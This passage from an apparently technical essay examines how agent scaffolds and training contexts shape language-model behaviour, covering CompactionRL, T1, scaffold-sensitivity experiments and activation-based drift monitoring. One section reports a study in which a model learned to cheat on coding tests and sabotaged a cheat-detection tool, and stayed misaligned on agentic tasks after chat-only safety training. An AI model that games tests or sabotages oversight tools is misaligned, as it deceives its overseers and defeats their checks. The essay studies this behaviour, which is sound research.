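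If no context is more than twice as common in the agent's work as in training, an error rate of 0.1% on the training distribution guarantees at most 0.2% for the agent. Suppose instead that contexts with five failed attempts make up 0.01% of training and 20% of the agent's work. Then R, the largest such ratio, is at least 2,000, and the upper bound on the agent's error rate is at least 200%, which rules nothing out. A tighter derivation would not help much, because a model could fail in every one of those contexts and add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate on the training distribution, while the agent would fail in at least 20% of its calls. If the agent meets some kind of context that never occurs in training, R is infinite.

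A model can still behave well when the guarantee is weak. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts from old chat data were fairly accurate on average, even though the recent models they tested were used in different conversations. R also has to refer to kinds of context, because almost every long text is new and has no meaningful frequency of its own. Grouping texts this way assumes that the model treats texts of the same kind alike, which researchers have to check by testing the model.

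### Safety training that stopped at chat

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported this kind of gap between chat and agentic tasks. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. One of the cheats ended the test program early with a code that signals success.

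The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also became misaligned in ways nobody had rewarded. When they used it in Claude Code to help build a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

The researchers also tried standard safety training, which rewards good responses to chat-like prompts. The resulting model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A laboratory that tested only chat would have concluded that the training had worked. Safety training with more varied prompts was effective, which suggests that poor coverage was a large part of the problem.

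Another remedy changed one line of the prompt during reinforcement learning to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. So the text in the training context changed what the model learned from the same kind of reward. In an agent, the scaffold supplies much of that text.

### Training on the system's own outputs

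A defender of the prediction claim can reply that developers now train models inside an agent loop as well as on chat, so contexts full of the model's earlier outputs become part of the training distribution. R then falls for these contexts, which are the ones that caused the problem.

Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that supervised training is a form of imitation learning and shares the weakness described earlier, which is that the model never practices recovering from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

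Ramos and colleagues combined the two methods. After supervised training, a 1.7-billion-parameter student model wrote eight answers to each prompt. An automatic check or a second model scored each answer, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher supplied its own probabilities for every token position in the student's text. The teacher thus gave guidance in states the student had reached, as in DAgger, whose error bound can grow only linearly with task length. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the student's score on the RULER test rose from 11.0 to 44.5. That gain includes the effect of supervised training, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of practicing on the student's own text. The work also concerned single answers to long prompts, with no tool results or edited files.

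An agent loop adds those. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward over runs. The earlier formula gives the probability of a run as a product of p terms, for the model, and U terms, for the scaffold and environment. Only the p terms depend on θ, so the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

average over runs of [reward × Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | xₜ)], summed over the turns t of each run

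Here ∇ log p(yₜ | xₜ) is the change in the weights that would most increase the log probability of the output yₜ, given the input xₜ. The U terms disappear because changing the weights doesn't change the scaffold's code. But the scaffold built every xₜ, and its code helped determine which runs occurred and how they ended, so the scaffold selects the contexts in which the model learns.

### Summaries that earn the final reward

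*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to compaction. Its coding agents have a budget of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the scaffold compacts the history, up to three times in a run, and normally keeps the last two turns alongside the summary.

At the end of a run, a check determines whether the agent completed the task. Li and colleagues use that result as the reward for everything the model wrote during the run, including the summaries. They don't score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed measure might not capture which details the agent will need later. If leaving out a file path tends to ruin the rest of the run, training should make such omissions less common.

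A summary written early in a run has a less direct effect on the outcome than the final edit. Li and colleagues account for this by multiplying the credit for each segment of the run by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is slightly less than 1. Without this factor, the training would treat every summary as though the final result came immediately after it. Removing the factor lowered one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 66.4% to 63.0%.

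The table compares this method with simpler ones on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Each figure is the average of three evaluation runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.7 points.

| Reinforcement learning | Compaction in use | GLM-4.7-Flash: SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash: Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air: SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air: Terminal-Bench |
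|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.3% | 14.6% | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None | Yes | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | No | 52.5% | 16.9% | 58.3% | 20.2% |
| Without compaction | Yes | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no training on summaries | Yes | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction and training on summaries | Yes | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

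Training on the summaries helped both models on both benchmarks and changed how they wrote summaries. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed during this training, but became shorter when Li and colleagues left the summaries out of training.

A gain from training in one scaffold may not carry over to another. Training without compaction raised GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score by 5 points when the scaffold did not compact. With compaction switched on, the trained model scored 2 points below the untrained one. GLM-4.5-Air, by contrast, gained more from the same kind of training when compaction was on.

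Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens. On SWE-bench, this model scored higher than the compaction-trained one in a long window (64.0% against 61.8%) but lower with compaction (62.8% against 66.4%). Each model therefore did better on SWE-bench in the setting that matched its training, but the compaction-trained model was ahead in both settings on Terminal-Bench. Some of these gaps are within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method's benefits don't consistently carry over to use without compaction.

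Li and colleagues report that this technique was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

### When the summarizer breaks during training

If the scaffold supplies the training contexts, a fault in the scaffold becomes a fault in the training data. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from training a 122-billion-parameter model to operate a Linux terminal. In one training campaign, the requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The scaffold then kept only a short fragment of the history.

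The agents repeated earlier work. The average run lengthened from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limit. Training still continued to produce runs and rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that a model in this position may use its capacity to learn to cope with avoidable memory loss.

They did not run a controlled comparison with a working summarizer, so this explanation of what the model learned is an interpretation. Longer runs are also an ambiguous sign, since the average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21 in their most successful campaign while performance improved.

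Even the software that schedules runs can change what a model learns. To avoid waiting for slow runs, Yang and colleagues' scheduler started about 560 at a time, kept the first 512 to finish and canceled the rest. Slow runs are more common on some kinds of task, so those tasks supplied less of the training data. The researchers gave partial credit on hard tasks to help the model learn from them, but canceled runs received none.

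The trained model solved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved slightly fewer in the same scaffold (63.8%), but it scores 70.1% in Claude Code on a public leaderboard. Yang and colleagues caution that they trained their model for the exact scaffold used in the test, while the developers of the competing models did not.

### Six scaffolds on simple web tasks

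Mu and colleagues separate what a scaffold offers from what a model has learned to do with it. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, separately in each of six scaffolds, producing six sets of weights. The tasks used simple web pages. In some tasks, the agent had to tick checkboxes that matched a list of words or their synonyms. In others, it had to click five numbered tiles in order, with the remaining numbers hidden after the first click.

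The basic scaffold allowed one click per decision. The others added, respectively:

- pairs of clicks in a single decision;
- an automatic check before important actions;
- an optional checking tool;
- an optional review by another model;
- extra instructions.

Each available action had a one-letter code, so the researchers could read the model's probability for each action directly. The tasks were also small enough to calculate the best possible policy in each scaffold.

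"Best" here has a specific meaning. The return counts success, reduces its value by 5% for each decision that passes, and subtracts a penalty for departing from the untrained model's probabilities. For the policy with the highest return, the odds between any two actions a and b satisfy

τ × log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = F(a) − F(b)

F is an action's score, which combines its long-term value with its probability under the untrained model. τ is a constant that Mu and colleagues set to 0.1. If one action's score is 0.2 higher than another's, the best policy is about 7.4 times as likely to choose it. Because the scaffold affects the scores, it would also affect how likely a perfectly trained policy is to choose each action, even though the policy would contain none of the scaffold's code.

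Real training moved the model toward this ideal, reducing the error in its scores by 69–90% in all six scaffolds. When Mu and colleagues tested every set of weights in every scaffold, the weights trained in each scaffold had the lowest error there.

#### Reversing the order of the fields

The model received each web page as a list of labeled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of these fields without changing their contents. Every action had the same effect and reward as before, and they held the penalty fixed, so the best policy did not change.

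The weights trained in the basic scaffold solved 85.0% of test tasks. Reversing the fields lowered this to 19.2% and changed the most probable action in 52% of states. Other harmless changes had smaller effects. Presenting the available actions as a list made almost no difference (86.0%), and reassigning their letter codes lowered success to between 57.1% and 68.2%.

These results are consistent with the reduction claim, because each reordering gives the model a different text. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that training teaches a model a skill it will apply in any reasonable scaffold. But they come from a small model with narrow training, and larger models with more varied training may be less sensitive to order. Mu and colleagues tested only the trained weights, so the test can't be used to tell how much of the sensitivity existed before training.

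#### Ceiling minus mismatch

A drop in performance after a change of scaffold can mean that the new scaffold is worse, or that the model hasn't yet learned to use it. Mu and colleagues separate these explanations with an exact equation:

return = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the highest return that any policy could achieve in the scaffold. The mismatch is how much of it this model loses through its own decisions, and equals

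τ / (1 − γ) × average of KL(P ‖ P*) over the states the model reaches

P is the model's policy, P* is the best policy, and γ is the discount for each decision, set to 0.95. KL measures how much the two policies differ and is zero when they agree. The average gives most weight to the states this model reaches most often, so a different model would have a different average even with the same errors. Training in a fixed scaffold can reduce the mismatch but does not change the ceiling, whereas changing the scaffold can change both.

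With the fields in their original order, the ceiling was 0.438 and the mismatch 0.015. Reversing the order left the ceiling unchanged but raised the mismatch to 0.484, so the return fell below zero.

The paired-click scaffold shows how a change that hurts a model at first can help it later. The researchers took the weights trained in the basic scaffold and tested them in the paired-click one. They then made two copies of the weights and trained one in each scaffold for the same additional time.

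| Weights | Scaffold in use | Ceiling | Mismatch | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the basic scaffold | Basic | 0.438 | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Trained in the basic scaffold | Paired clicks | 0.450 | 0.137 | 0.313 | 72.9% |
| Trained longer in the basic scaffold | Basic | 0.438 | 0.015 | 0.423 | 83.4% |
| Then trained with paired clicks | Paired clicks | 0.450 | 0.019 | 0.431 | 88.2% |
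| Then trained with paired clicks | Basic | 0.438 | 0.051 | 0.386 | 78.3% |

A developer who tried the new scaffold with the existing weights would have rejected it, because success fell by 12 points. After the model was trained further, the new scaffold produced the best result in the table. The same training made the model worse in its original scaffold.

The equation also gives the condition for such a reversal. The retrained model beats the original if its remaining mismatch is smaller than the original mismatch plus the rise in the ceiling. Here that sum was 0.027 and the remaining mismatch was 0.019, so return improved by only 0.008, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.014. The interval reflects variation between tasks, not between repeated training runs.

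Mu and colleagues repeated the comparison for other pairs of scaffolds. They chose the nine changes that lowered the return at first but left room for a net gain. After further training, all seven changes that raised the ceiling had increased the return, while the two that lowered it had not. Task success rose less consistently, and it fell by half a point in one of the seven cases.

They had recorded predictions for eight of these changes beforehand, using the ceilings and the mismatch of weights trained from the start in the new scaffold. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual gains, compared with 0.17 for the initial drop in return. This method successfully forecast the results of training, but it required weights already trained in the new scaffold and a complete solution of the task.

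Nobody can calculate the ceiling for ordinary coding tasks, so Mu and colleagues estimated it by substituting a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the best policy. They ran Qwen3.5-9B in five coding scaffolds, where its success rate ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling ranked the five scaffolds correctly, which neither estimate did alone. The evidence is thin, since the estimates came from three tasks and the top two scaffolds differed by only 0.001. The method also required recorded runs of the agent in each scaffold.

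### A second route into the model

Step 2 of the argument is that a scaffold reaches the model only through the context. This can be true throughout a run and still leave out something important that happened before it. If h is the scaffold now in use and g is the scaffold the developers used in training, then

p(y | c, h, θ) = p(y | c, θ), but θ depends on g

The equation restates the earlier premise with the weights written out. But the training scaffold helped determine those weights, and its influence remains after developers replace it. The scaffold therefore also acts through the weights, and the argument does not account for this.

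The omission has little effect on the reduction claim, which takes the finished model as given, but it weakens the prediction claim more. A scaling law describes a model by its size and the amount of training text. Two models could match on both and still prefer different actions because their developers trained them in different scaffolds. To predict what either will do, a researcher would also need to include the training scaffold as a variable.

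Training inside a scaffold also complicates experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold. One of the scaffolds may resemble the one used in training, which would give it an advantage it wouldn't have with another model. This could produce some of the interactions between models and scaffolds described earlier.

The evidence for such an advantage in commercial products is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in several scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's own Claude Code on two of the three sets, but scored 8 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex. These results are only indirect evidence about training, because a company may train its models in many scaffolds, and a scaffold can suit a model for other reasons.

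*Finding the Right Fit* also cites two findings that are more direct. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed. A system called Polar trained one model in several existing scaffolds, and the gains ranged from 0.6 points in the model's own Qwen Code to 22.6 points in Codex. One plausible explanation for the small gain in Qwen Code is that the model already fitted that scaffold well.

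Developers can respond by training a model in many scaffolds at once. This should lower R for each scaffold and discourage habits that work in only one, such as relying on the order of the fields. A new scaffold may still produce contexts that none of the training scaffolds did.

### Which findings may carry over

Some results of training-time science depend more than others on the distribution of contexts. A benchmark score or a value of L is an average over one distribution, so like a replay forecast it may no longer apply once a new scaffold changes how often each context occurs.

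A finding about a mechanism describes how some feature of the context changes the output. For example, induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the text, and an agent's history is full of patterns. A researcher can therefore expect a model to tend to repeat the format of its previous tool calls, even in a scaffold that nobody has built yet. If self-conditioning also comes from learning by example, as Sinha and colleagues proposed, it should appear in many scaffolds, though its strength will vary.

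Mechanisms can change with training too. Reinforcement learning is one proposed reason the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering resisted self-conditioning. So a finding about a mechanism is most useful as a hypothesis to test on the current weights, often with single calls.

Ceiling minus mismatch carries over in a stronger sense, because it is a theorem that holds for any scaffold satisfying its assumptions. The ceiling and the mismatch still have to be measured in the scaffold in question.

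Measurements inside the network are another candidate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a language model's default persona, the helpful assistant, is linked to a particular direction in its activations. If v is that direction, written as a list of numbers of length 1, and a is the model's activation at some point in a text, then the position along the axis is the product

v · a

A falling value would mean the model is moving away from the assistant persona. Deliberate prompting can cause this, and so can some ordinary conversations.

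Such a measure has an advantage over a test score because software can calculate it for any context the model receives, including turn 300 of a run in an unfamiliar scaffold. It could warn an operator of drift before the agent does anything harmful. But it only monitors a run already under way, and predicting the drift before the run would still require knowing which contexts will occur.

The axis may also fail to carry over to agents. A value that indicates drift in a conversation might mean something else in a context that is mostly code and error messages, and reinforcement learning inside a scaffold could change how the network represents the persona. A developer could check this by finding the axis again after such training, comparing it with the old one, and testing whether low values still precede unusual behavior in recorded agent runs.
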